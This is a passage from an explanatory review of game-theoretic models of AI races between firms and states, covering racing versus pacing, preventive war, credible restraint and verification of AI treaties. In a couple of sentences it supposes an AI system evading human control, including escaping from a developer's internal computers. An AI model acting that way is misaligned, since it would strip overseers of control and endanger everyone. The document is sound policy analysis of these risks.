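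The first assumption is closer to the truth if the first AGI determines the outcome, but Polborn's may be closer if many companies deploy powerful systems side by side. Polborn also assumes that all the systems share one threshold, so a second system at the same level adds no danger. If each system instead had its own independent chance of causing the catastrophe, and developers made the same choices, the total risk with α at 3 would be 13 percent with two developers and 23 percent with ten. The reassuring result about the number of developers therefore holds only if the dangers are closely correlated as well as widely spread.

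### Customers who want safety

Competition can also reward care if customers avoid unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

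An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. For two equal firms, Tsoy's profit formula implies that when one lowers its accident costs, its rival loses γ/2 of what it gains, where γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When γ is 0.8, the rival's loss is 40 percent of the gain. The firms therefore tend to buy more safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may buy too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one lowers profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

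Tsoy restricts the analysis to smaller errors, and the mechanism depends on features that a catastrophe lacks. A firm whose chatbot fails bears the loss and can do better next time. Customers also benefit personally from choosing well, as a passenger does by switching to a more careful airline. But a customer who switched to a more careful AI developer would be just as exposed to a catastrophe as a neighbour who stayed, and few people will pay much more for protection that everyone gets anyway.

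Customer demand might still help indirectly if the work that prevents small failures also prevents large ones. Making a system follow instructions reliably could prevent both, but training it to avoid offensive language would probably do little to stop it from evading human control.

Competition can also slow deployment by giving firms a reason to wait and learn from a rival's experience. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to be first but may also hold back for this reason. They call the holding back insufficient entry, because entry falls short of the level that would maximise joint profit. A society worried about accidents might welcome the delay, but it protects nobody if the first firm's mistake is a catastrophe.

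### A shared prize, a flexible budget and safety that pays

Most of the alarming results depend on a large reward for coming first. Polborn's contest can also describe firms that each take a share of the market. If shares are proportional to strength (α = 1), the risk for two developers in the example above is 2.3 percent instead of 42 percent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the prize has a similar effect to lowering enmity.

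Sharing the prize can even reverse the effect of fragmentation. Suppose the ten poor firms in the budget example split the prize equally whoever wins. Each would then get a tenth of the benefit from AGI but suffer the whole harm. The risk would fall from 29 to about 4 percent, and the average time to AGI would rise from three and a half years to about 26. A windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits, would move firms some way in this direction, as would a lead that turned out to be temporary.

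The fixed budget matters less for the danger itself. Polborn's developers have no budget and pay nothing to loosen or tighten restrictions, yet they can be extremely reckless. Fragmentation can also increase danger when total resources aren't fixed. In the example, ten rich firms are more dangerous than one, even though together they have ten times as much money. But extra resources help on one side of the critical size and hurt on the other only if the budget binds. If a firm can already raise money for any safety work it considers worthwhile, giving it more changes little.

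These results depend on safety slowing a team down. If a team's safety added to its score in the first model instead of reducing it, every team would choose full safety, however many rivals it had and however much it hated them. Tsoy comes close to this case by assuming that additional safety training never makes the product less useful. In practice, some safety work probably helps a developer compete and some slows it down. Developers have good commercial reasons to make systems that follow instructions, but fewer to spend six months looking for a danger that may not exist. The contest models apply to the second kind of work, and they probably overstate how much it sets back a developer that can pause for it and then resume.

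## Models of a race that unfolds over time

In the contest models, each developer decides once how careful to be. Real developers can wait, respond to what their rivals do, and start again after a pause. Economists who add time to the race disagree about whether doing so makes restraint easier. In one model, two players deploy AGI even though both expect to lose by it. In another, fear of a common disaster can keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace without a regulator.

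### The value of waiting

A firm that can postpone an irreversible decision holds what economists call a real option. Suppose a launch costs 10 and the product will be worth either 18 or 6, with equal probability. Launching today earns 2 on average. A firm that waits until it knows the product's value launches only if that value is 18, so it earns 8 half the time, or 4 on average. If the two possible values were 24 and 0, launching today would still earn 2 on average, but waiting would earn 7. Greater risk therefore normally encourages delay.

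A rival can destroy the value of waiting by taking the market first. The economist Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two rivals may still both delay investing if the technology is uncertain enough. But in her model, a firm whose investment fails loses only what it invested.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a preprint from December 2025, the finance scholar David Tan changes that last assumption. Two players are each able to deploy AGI. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets its whole value V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

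Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Leading beats following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. Two other thresholds do depend on D. One is the value at which the leader gains from deploying at all, and the other is the value at which a social planner would deploy, counting the harm to both players. If I is 1 and π is 0.8, the thresholds for V are:

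| | Formula | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following | I/π | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The leader gains from deploying | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| The two players gain jointly | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 11.25 | 21.25 |

Suppose V is 4 and D is 20. The leader expects −1.8 and the follower −4, so each would rather lead than follow, though both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens this range because it raises the second threshold and leaves the first unchanged.

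Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back. Its payoff from waiting is then about 0 instead of −(1 − π)D, so a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, deploying first reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D, or 2 in the example. That exceeds the cost of 1, so the player would deploy even a system worth nothing to it. The worse the player thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this motive becomes.

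### When delay buys safety

The comparison between leading and following assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. But the timing of the rival's deployment also matters, because π rises with the time spent on safety research. Tan compares both players' payoffs at the same moment, with the same π.

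Suppose instead that if one player holds back, the other deploys a year later, when π has risen from 0.8 to 0.85. Deploying first is still worth 2.2 before counting the catastrophe, but waiting reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.05D, so waiting is better if D is above 44. The size of the catastrophe affects the choice again when one player's delay makes the eventual deployment safer.

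Tan's preprint describes how V fluctuates over time, as real-options models do, but its thresholds don't depend on those fluctuations. It therefore doesn't show that the option to wait is worthless, and Tan leaves pricing that option to later work.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model players who compete to deploy a risky technology and can learn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues model firms that may hold back to learn from a rival's launch, and find that a premature rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

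### Warning disasters and liability

Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not be enough to frighten the racers into cooperating, although many people expect it would. If the disaster only raises the players' estimates of D, the first threshold doesn't change, and a player who thinks its rival is careless speeds up.

A disaster could also change the players' view of π. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 1.25 to 2 because the prize is less likely, but that is still too low to stop players who value AGI at 4. Tan qualifies the claim, allowing that a severe enough disaster might lead governments to change the payoffs.

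One such change is a liability penalty, which Tan adds to the leader's cost alone if the system proves unsafe. A penalty of 2D raises the first threshold to the planner's, which is 11.25 in the example. A penalty of D is enough to raise it to 6.25, where the original suicide region ended. Since nobody can collect after an existential catastrophe, the leader would have to hand over the money before deploying.

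Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. But the scheme as he describes it may need a much smaller one. In his formula, the leader loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe, whereas in his text it loses the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, even if the system proves safe. A guaranteed penalty deters more than one that applies a fifth of the time, so a deposit of 8 would be enough in the example instead of 40. The certificate would then have to be reliable, because a leader that had one would pay nothing.

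The leader could instead share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of V also raises the first threshold to 11.25. Both remedies need a government or treaty that can bind the winner, which is hard to reconcile with Tan's assumption that the winner will dominate everyone else.

### A safety threshold that moves

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no final prize. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability A is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as research and institutions improve. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, and they go on facing it during a pause until safety catches up. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability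 B earns

exp(αA − βB)

where α measures how much its own progress raises its profit and β, which is smaller, how much its rival's progress lowers it. Development itself costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate r.

If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace themselves along the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when the hazard exceeds that amount. If the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

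Now take a leader at the threshold whose rival always races. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or not, so the leader compares the hazard only with its own extra growth, (1 − g)α. Below that cutoff, racing is its best reply. There are therefore three regimes:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
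- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because a joint slowdown also prevents the rival's extra progress, which a firm cannot do by slowing down alone.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Starting level at the safety threshold, the firms get these payoffs for each unit of their current profit rate:

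| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

Their own case has an effective hazard of 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace, but each would race if it expected the other to race no matter what.

### How dangerous racing has to be

These numbers have no unit of time. For a sense of scale, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and equal progress by its rival lowers them at 25 percent a year. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and firms discount at 30 percent a year. The cutoffs are then hazards of 12.5 and 25 percent a year. Below 12.5 percent, permanent pacing fails, even though ten years at a hazard of 10 percent would bring a 63 percent risk of catastrophe.

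The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits. A government that also counted lives would want the firms to pace at a far lower hazard. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about harm to society.

Safety work that lowers the hazard above the threshold can create danger by moving firms into the low-hazard regime. If the hazard falls from 20 to 10 percent a year, pacing is no longer an equilibrium, and two firms that faced no danger may start to race. Research that raises the threshold faster discourages racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the hazard stays at 20 percent, the cutoffs fall to 5 and 10 percent, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

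Even so, very fast safety progress does not always rule out a race. A racing firm then outpaces safety only slightly, so if the hazard is proportional to the distance above the threshold, the firm faces little danger for a long time. For some hazards of this kind, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

### When the leader stops

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader may move a chosen distance past the safety threshold, then wait until the threshold or the rival reaches it. It may instead pause immediately or never pause, depending on the size of its lead and how far past the threshold it already is.

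In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, the leader starts exactly at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the leader's payoff from having paced is 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If both then pace instead, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the leader a payoff of about 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects to happen once the rival has caught up.

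The rule also means that racing above the threshold does not prove that pacing has failed. With different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader does best to race a little further before pausing. Someone who saw only the first stage could easily mistake this for an endless race.

The firms will not wait indefinitely for safety, though. In the yearly illustration with a hazard of 20 percent, two evenly matched firms above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months. If they were further ahead of safety, they would keep racing, because a longer pause would mean too much lost growth and too much danger in the meantime. So an industry that has gone far past the safe level may be unable to stop by itself, even if it could have paced itself from the start.

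### The threat of a renewed race

Firms can also sustain pacing with a threat. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. This threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then itself an equilibrium. The threat also requires pauses to be reversible, because a firm that had permanently given up development could not punish the other for breaking away.

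Fudenberg and Koh prove that under this ceiling on the hazard, firms that start tied at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to them as mutual racing. The condition holds for a wide range of profit formulas.

But if the firms are patient enough, they may earn more by cooperating in a different way from pacing, taking turns to develop beyond the safe level. This is possible in the yearly illustration at a hazard of 15 percent. A government that encouraged AI companies to coordinate would therefore have to watch what they agreed on.

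### Hidden internal models

In the models so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. But AI companies usually have internal systems that their rivals and the public know little about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between building a system and deploying it. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap.

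Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Between the two cutoffs, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag, and below the lower cutoff they can't sustain it at all. The table gives the maximum lag for the yearly illustration, along with the longest pause that two tied firms would accept when each sees the other's progress immediately. The table assumes that the hazard is the same at every level above the threshold.

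| Hazard per year | Longest pause | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 15% | 6 months | 14 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 4.5 years |

Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle only when pacing is barely better than racing. In that case, firms can gain from letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh mention that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, could do this as an "embedded evaluator".

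They also assume that an internal system poses no danger until its developer deploys it. This is doubtful for the worst accidents, since a system could escape human control from the developer's own computers. If internal systems are dangerous, a secret race puts the cheating firm at risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive but more harmful.

### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops advancing its technology cannot resume. They justify this assumption by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has, but its rival's further progress reduces those profits. The danger comes only from advancing, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

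If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they race. A firm left alone in the race stops once the hazard exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. Each firm therefore knows that, beyond that point, the other will stop if it does, so neither goes further.

The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms split a prize according to their relative technology, and the hazard grows as they advance. With one set of numbers from their charts, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop at a cumulative risk of 44 percent, while two competitors might continue until it reached 78 percent.

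Slow news makes matters worse. In another example, the hazard is so high that both firms would like to stop at once. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a hazard of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, a firm's payoffs for each unit of its current profit rate are:

- 10 if both stop;
- 1.18 if both race forever;
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

If the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice that a firm has stopped, stopping first is worth less than racing. Endless racing is then an equilibrium, though there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. If the rival notices sooner, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the firms enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the delay in noticing is short enough, the resulting overshoot is roughly proportional to it.

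### Trust and faster monitoring

Firms may also fear that a rival will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm assign some probability to its rival being rational. Suppose that news in the example above takes 2 units of time to arrive on average. When that probability is below about 9 percent, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, it is worthwhile for a firm to stop first in the hope that its rival follows. Two rational firms might still race forever, but this becomes less likely as that probability rises.

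These figures are low because the hazard is so high that a firm expects disaster almost immediately and therefore has little to lose by trusting its rival.

Better monitoring can hurt at moderate levels of trust. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can agree to stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmation, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, one firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon.

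This argument is only against small improvements in monitoring. It also applies less when a firm that stops can start again if it finds its rival still racing.

Tan expects that monitoring would calm players who can see that their rival is years from AGI, but that it might provoke a player that is behind to deploy an unsafe system when it sees the leader about to reach AGI.

### Why the models disagree

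In Tan's model, one deployment ends the race, so the winner takes its prize and the loser has no chance to respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms earn profits for as long as they survive, so a catastrophe destroys a business they already have. A firm that slows down falls behind but keeps its customers, and it can race again if its rival takes advantage.

In both models, a firm gains no safety by holding back if its rival will go ahead regardless. Tan's follower suffers the catastrophe whether or not it held back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot lower the danger by slowing down, since the rival sets the frontier. However, the rival in Fudenberg and Koh's model may respond to restraint, whereas Tan assumes that it won't.

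Today's AI industry looks more like a market with continuing profits. Several developers sell competing systems, and one that releases a model a few months late stays in business. Tan's model would fit a final step that gave one developer lasting dominance. A race could begin with continuing profits and end with such a step. Pacing might then fail well before the end, because the threat of a renewed race does little to deter a firm that expects to win before its rival can respond.

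### What the models leave out

All three models have two players. Tan argues that the catastrophe cancels out with any number of players. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more than two firms if each immediately sees the others stop. Trust is harder to achieve with more players. If nine rivals are each 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, independently of one another, the chance that all nine are willing is only 39 percent.

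The safety threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rises at a speed that no firm can change. In practice, safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, so slower development could also slow safety progress. In the yearly illustration with a hazard of 15 percent, pacing still beats racing if it slows safety progress to half of full speed, but not if it slows it to 30 percent. Pacing could instead speed up safety progress if firms moved researchers from capabilities to safety while they waited.

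Both firms also know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how much capability is safe, so a firm that sets the threshold higher than its rival could appear to be cheating while keeping to what it thought was the agreed pace. If the rival responded by racing, it would end the pause that the threat of racing was meant to protect.

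## Bargaining between rival states and the problem of commitment

A firm in the models above can punish its rival only by racing. A state can also attack, and no court will enforce its promises. This is why Katzke and Futerman warn that a country close to a decisive lead in AI could provoke an attack. Political scientists developed much of the theory for this case by asking why wars happen.

### The range of possible deals

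Fearon imagines two states, A and B, that dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − a and p + b

This bargaining range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever war is costly. In Fearon's example, the states dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

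A stronger state gets better terms, but strength alone doesn't give it a reason to fight. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 percent, the range would run from $60 to $100, and war would still waste $40.

### Hidden strength

The range is harder to find when each side has private information. If both states in Fearon's example are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

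War is possible even when two states agree on who would probably win. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, each is equally likely to win a war, and war would cost A $10. A doesn't know what war would cost B, but thinks any figure from $0 to $40 is equally likely. A could demand $50, which B would always accept. A's best demand under Fearon's formula is $65, which raises its expected payoff to about $56 but leads to war 37.5 percent of the time.

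Asking B doesn't help, because B has reason to understate its costs. Offering proof can also hurt the state that offers it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia underestimated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct this just by announcing its strength, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI makes such mistakes more likely. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody can measure an AI system's military value very precisely. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

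Better information doesn't always prevent war, though. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Similarly, proof that a rival really was close to gaining an AI lead could make an attack more likely. Erik Gartzke adds in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so we cannot use the theory to predict which crises will end in war.

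### Stakes that cannot be split

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because only one side can have the prize. Control of the first superintelligence might be an example. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could cause war in principle, but he thought states could usually get around the problem by making side payments, taking turns or drawing lots. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

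Powell argues that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem, and that indivisibility itself is never the obstacle to a settlement. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, both sides would do better to hold a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6, because the odds are the same and neither side suffers the damage of a war. But the loser of the lottery could still fight instead of accepting the result.

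### Preventive war

Commitment problems become severe when power is about to shift. Suppose now that the two states dispute something that yields 1 each year. Every year A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 this year, rises to p2 next year and stays there. Both states value a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year, and war causes B a one-off loss of c.

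If B fights now, it expects

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c

If B waits, A will use its new strength next year to demand as much as it can without provoking a war. That leaves B with only what fighting would then be worth. The most that A can offer now is everything this year, so B's best possible payoff from peace is

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c]

B attacks if fighting now is worth more, which simplifies to

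δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²c

If δ = 0.9, the whole stream of yearly gains is worth 10. If A's chance of winning also rises from 50 to 70 percent and war costs 2, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.02, so B attacks. Fighting now is worth 3 to B, while peace is worth at most 1.9.

A permanent equal split would give each side 5, which both would prefer to war. But B knows that A could demand 90 percent from next year on. Fearon emphasises that B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear a later attack by A. He sees this motive in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, when its leaders worried about growing Russian power. Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger.

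### How much the cost of war matters

The factor (1 − δ)² is only 0.01 in the example, which suggests that the cost of war hardly matters. This is because B bears most of this cost even in peace, since a stronger A can threaten a costly war to push B's share down.

However, A can't push B's share below zero. In the example, B gets nothing after the shift once c reaches 3. Above that level the formula no longer applies, and B chooses between fighting now, which is worth 5 − c, and having the whole stake for a single year, which is worth 1. So B attacks only if c is below 4, whereas the formula would put the limit at 13.

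Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If the states are patient, he finds that B is sure to attack when A's chance of winning will rise in one step by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold is 25 percentage points. A sudden rise of 40 points would therefore cause a war, but eight yearly rises of 5 points would not meet the condition, because A could compensate B for each year's loss. If war destroys half the value or more, no shift is large enough to meet it.

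A nuclear war would surely destroy more than half, so it is hard to explain with these models why a state would deliberately start one to stop an AI project. It is easier to explain why a state might try something less destructive, such as a cyberattack on a data centre, and perhaps misjudge the consequences.

An advantage from striking first adds to the danger. In the $100 dispute, if whichever side attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, each side needs at least $45 to resist attacking, so the range of peaceful splits shrinks from $40 to $10. Above 70 percent, no split would keep both sides from attacking, even though both still prefer peace. Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. Even if such fears are mistaken, they could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

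### How well an AI lead fits

If AI systems soon do much of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow into a large one within months, and the leader's military power might grow with it. This would be the large, rapid shift in power in Powell's condition. The leader would also struggle to promise restraint credibly, because it has never held such power before and nobody could punish it for breaking its promise.

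How well the model fits AI depends on whether a lead would be decisive. In the yearly example, B attacks only if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 58 percent. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts AI would neutralise nuclear deterrents, because states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think spies would soon erase any lead. A lead that B could expect to reverse is less dangerous than the permanent shift in power in the model.

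Uncertainty about when the shift will come also matters. If B knows that the shift is ten years away, it has no reason to attack today and can keep what it has until just before the shift. But suppose B sees only a probability h that A's chance of winning will jump from 50 to 70 percent next year. To keep the peace, A must then give B at least 0.3 + 1.8h of the stake this year. That is 30 percent if h is zero, 48 percent if h is 10 percent, and 84 percent if h is 30 percent. If h is above about 39 percent, A cannot offer enough, because B would require more than the whole stake.

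Today's uncertainty about AI therefore favours peace, but only while the uncertainty lasts. A dramatic demonstration could raise h quickly. Because its effect depends on how the rival interprets it, governments could go to war over a decisive lead that was never technically possible.

### Credible restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the model, this means that A makes a believable promise about what it will demand after its power has grown.

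In the yearly example, where war costs 2, A can keep B from attacking by giving B the whole stake this year and promising it about 22 percent in every later year. If the promise weren't binding, A could cut B's share to 10 percent. Breaking it would gain A about 12 percent of the stake a year, worth 1.2 in total. The promise would be credible if A handed over a deposit larger than 1.2 that it would lose by breaking its word.

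Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, but they worry that the gains from exploiting a decisive lead could exceed any deposit. A sum that looks enormous today might look trivial after AI had made the United States far richer. The holder of the money would also have to be someone the United States could not coerce.

Other signals are weaker. If the United States spent money to show good faith, an aggressive government would spend it too, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack until its lead was secure. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion. A new government, or the same leaders with new power, might also have different goals.

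Patell and Guest also consider removing the option to attack. A developer could build AI systems that are unable to help destroy another state or that refuse to. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and an adversary would have to check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. A harmless-looking research system might also invent a weapon or help to build a successor that lacks these limits.

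None of these measures is likely to reassure a rival completely, but that may not be necessary. In the example, even if B is certain that A's power will jump, it can accept peace if it sees at least a 61 percent chance that A will keep a promise to leave B's position unchanged. Patell and Guest similarly argue that several imperfect measures could be enough for an adversary that already doubts the lead is possible or would last.

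### Technology in exchange for limits

A leader could also try to pay a laggard to hold back. Stafford and Trager (2022) argue in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, that simple payments work badly. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal.

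Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share older technology instead. In their model, two states build up knowledge through research, and any discovery may be transformative AI. Research also risks accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes, and the laggard is still close enough to make this a real threat.

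The size of the gap between the states can determine whether the deal works. In one numerical case, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader prefers to race because it no longer has enough to fear. A large gap can still bring peace if everyday AI advances are worth little, since a distant laggard then gives up or accepts a deal.

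Constant sharing also avoids a danger that Fearon describes, in which a concession strengthens the receiver and leads to further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A deal that let the laggard close the gap could give the leader the same fear.

Stafford and Trager's historical model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states receive help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. The treaty doesn't fully explain this restraint, because many of the others are protected by an ally's nuclear weapons. Some critics also think civilian help has spread weapons knowledge.

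Applying the deal to a decisive AI lead raises a more serious problem, because the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model can race but cannot attack. The laggard accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first, and the leader shares nothing at that last step. The deal could therefore prevent a race for years and still end in the situation where a preventive attack is most tempting.

### Threats of sabotage

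In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using that temptation as a deterrent. They argue that a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Writers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

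Sabotage could let the declining state stop the shift in power with much smaller losses than war. If the leader expects the sabotage to succeed, it has little reason to attempt the project. But sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter the leader. If success is worth ten times what the project costs, the leader should still go ahead unless its chance of failure is above 90 percent.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is also weak. A state can wait for a nuclear attack and then retaliate, whereas sabotage is useless once the rival has its decisive lead. The state must therefore judge when a rival's project is becoming dangerous, but a better algorithm is much harder to see than a new data centre. If it can't tell, it may attack too early or too late.

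The leader can respond by hiding its computers, spreading them over many sites or building them underground. Sabotage would then be less likely to work, so the rival has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. This is the preventive-war problem again, because the rival expects its ability to sabotage to decline. The leader may also retaliate, which could turn a limited attack into a destructive war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make clear in advance what would provoke sabotage. This would reduce the danger of misunderstanding, but both sides would still need to be able to see when someone had crossed the line.

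### Verification against a clock

A treaty that limits both sides would prevent the shift itself, provided that each can detect cheating in time to respond. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors failed badly. It concludes that this record supports qualified optimism about agreements on compute-intensive AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the same caveat as Katzke and Futerman about better algorithms and dispersed training.

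Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that a treaty can become harder to enforce even if everyone obeys it. Suppose two countries agree to stop advancing their AI systems when one is six months ahead of the other, but their stock of compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. The capability gap doesn't change, but with more compute, a country that cheats can cross it faster.

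At the start of the pause, a follower that broke the agreement would take 12 months to catch the leader. About 81 percent of its initial progress would come from ideas that spread from the leader. At its initial speed it would close the gap in under eight months, but it would slow down as it got closer because there would be less to copy. After two years of extra compute, its own research would be four times as productive, and it would catch up in 5.74 months.

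The leader needs that time to discover the cheating and restart its own development. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it within 12 months, but only a 45 percent chance within 5.74 months. To deter cheating equally well, the countries must pay for more inspections as the pause goes on. Eventually the inspections would cost more than the agreement is worth to one of them.

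In Gan's example, this happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. The results for different terms are:

| Terms | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Safety research helps because it makes continued cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, longer than any of these terms allows. These numbers are again illustrative, and some may be too generous. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, but the agreement would fail sooner if that time also shrank.

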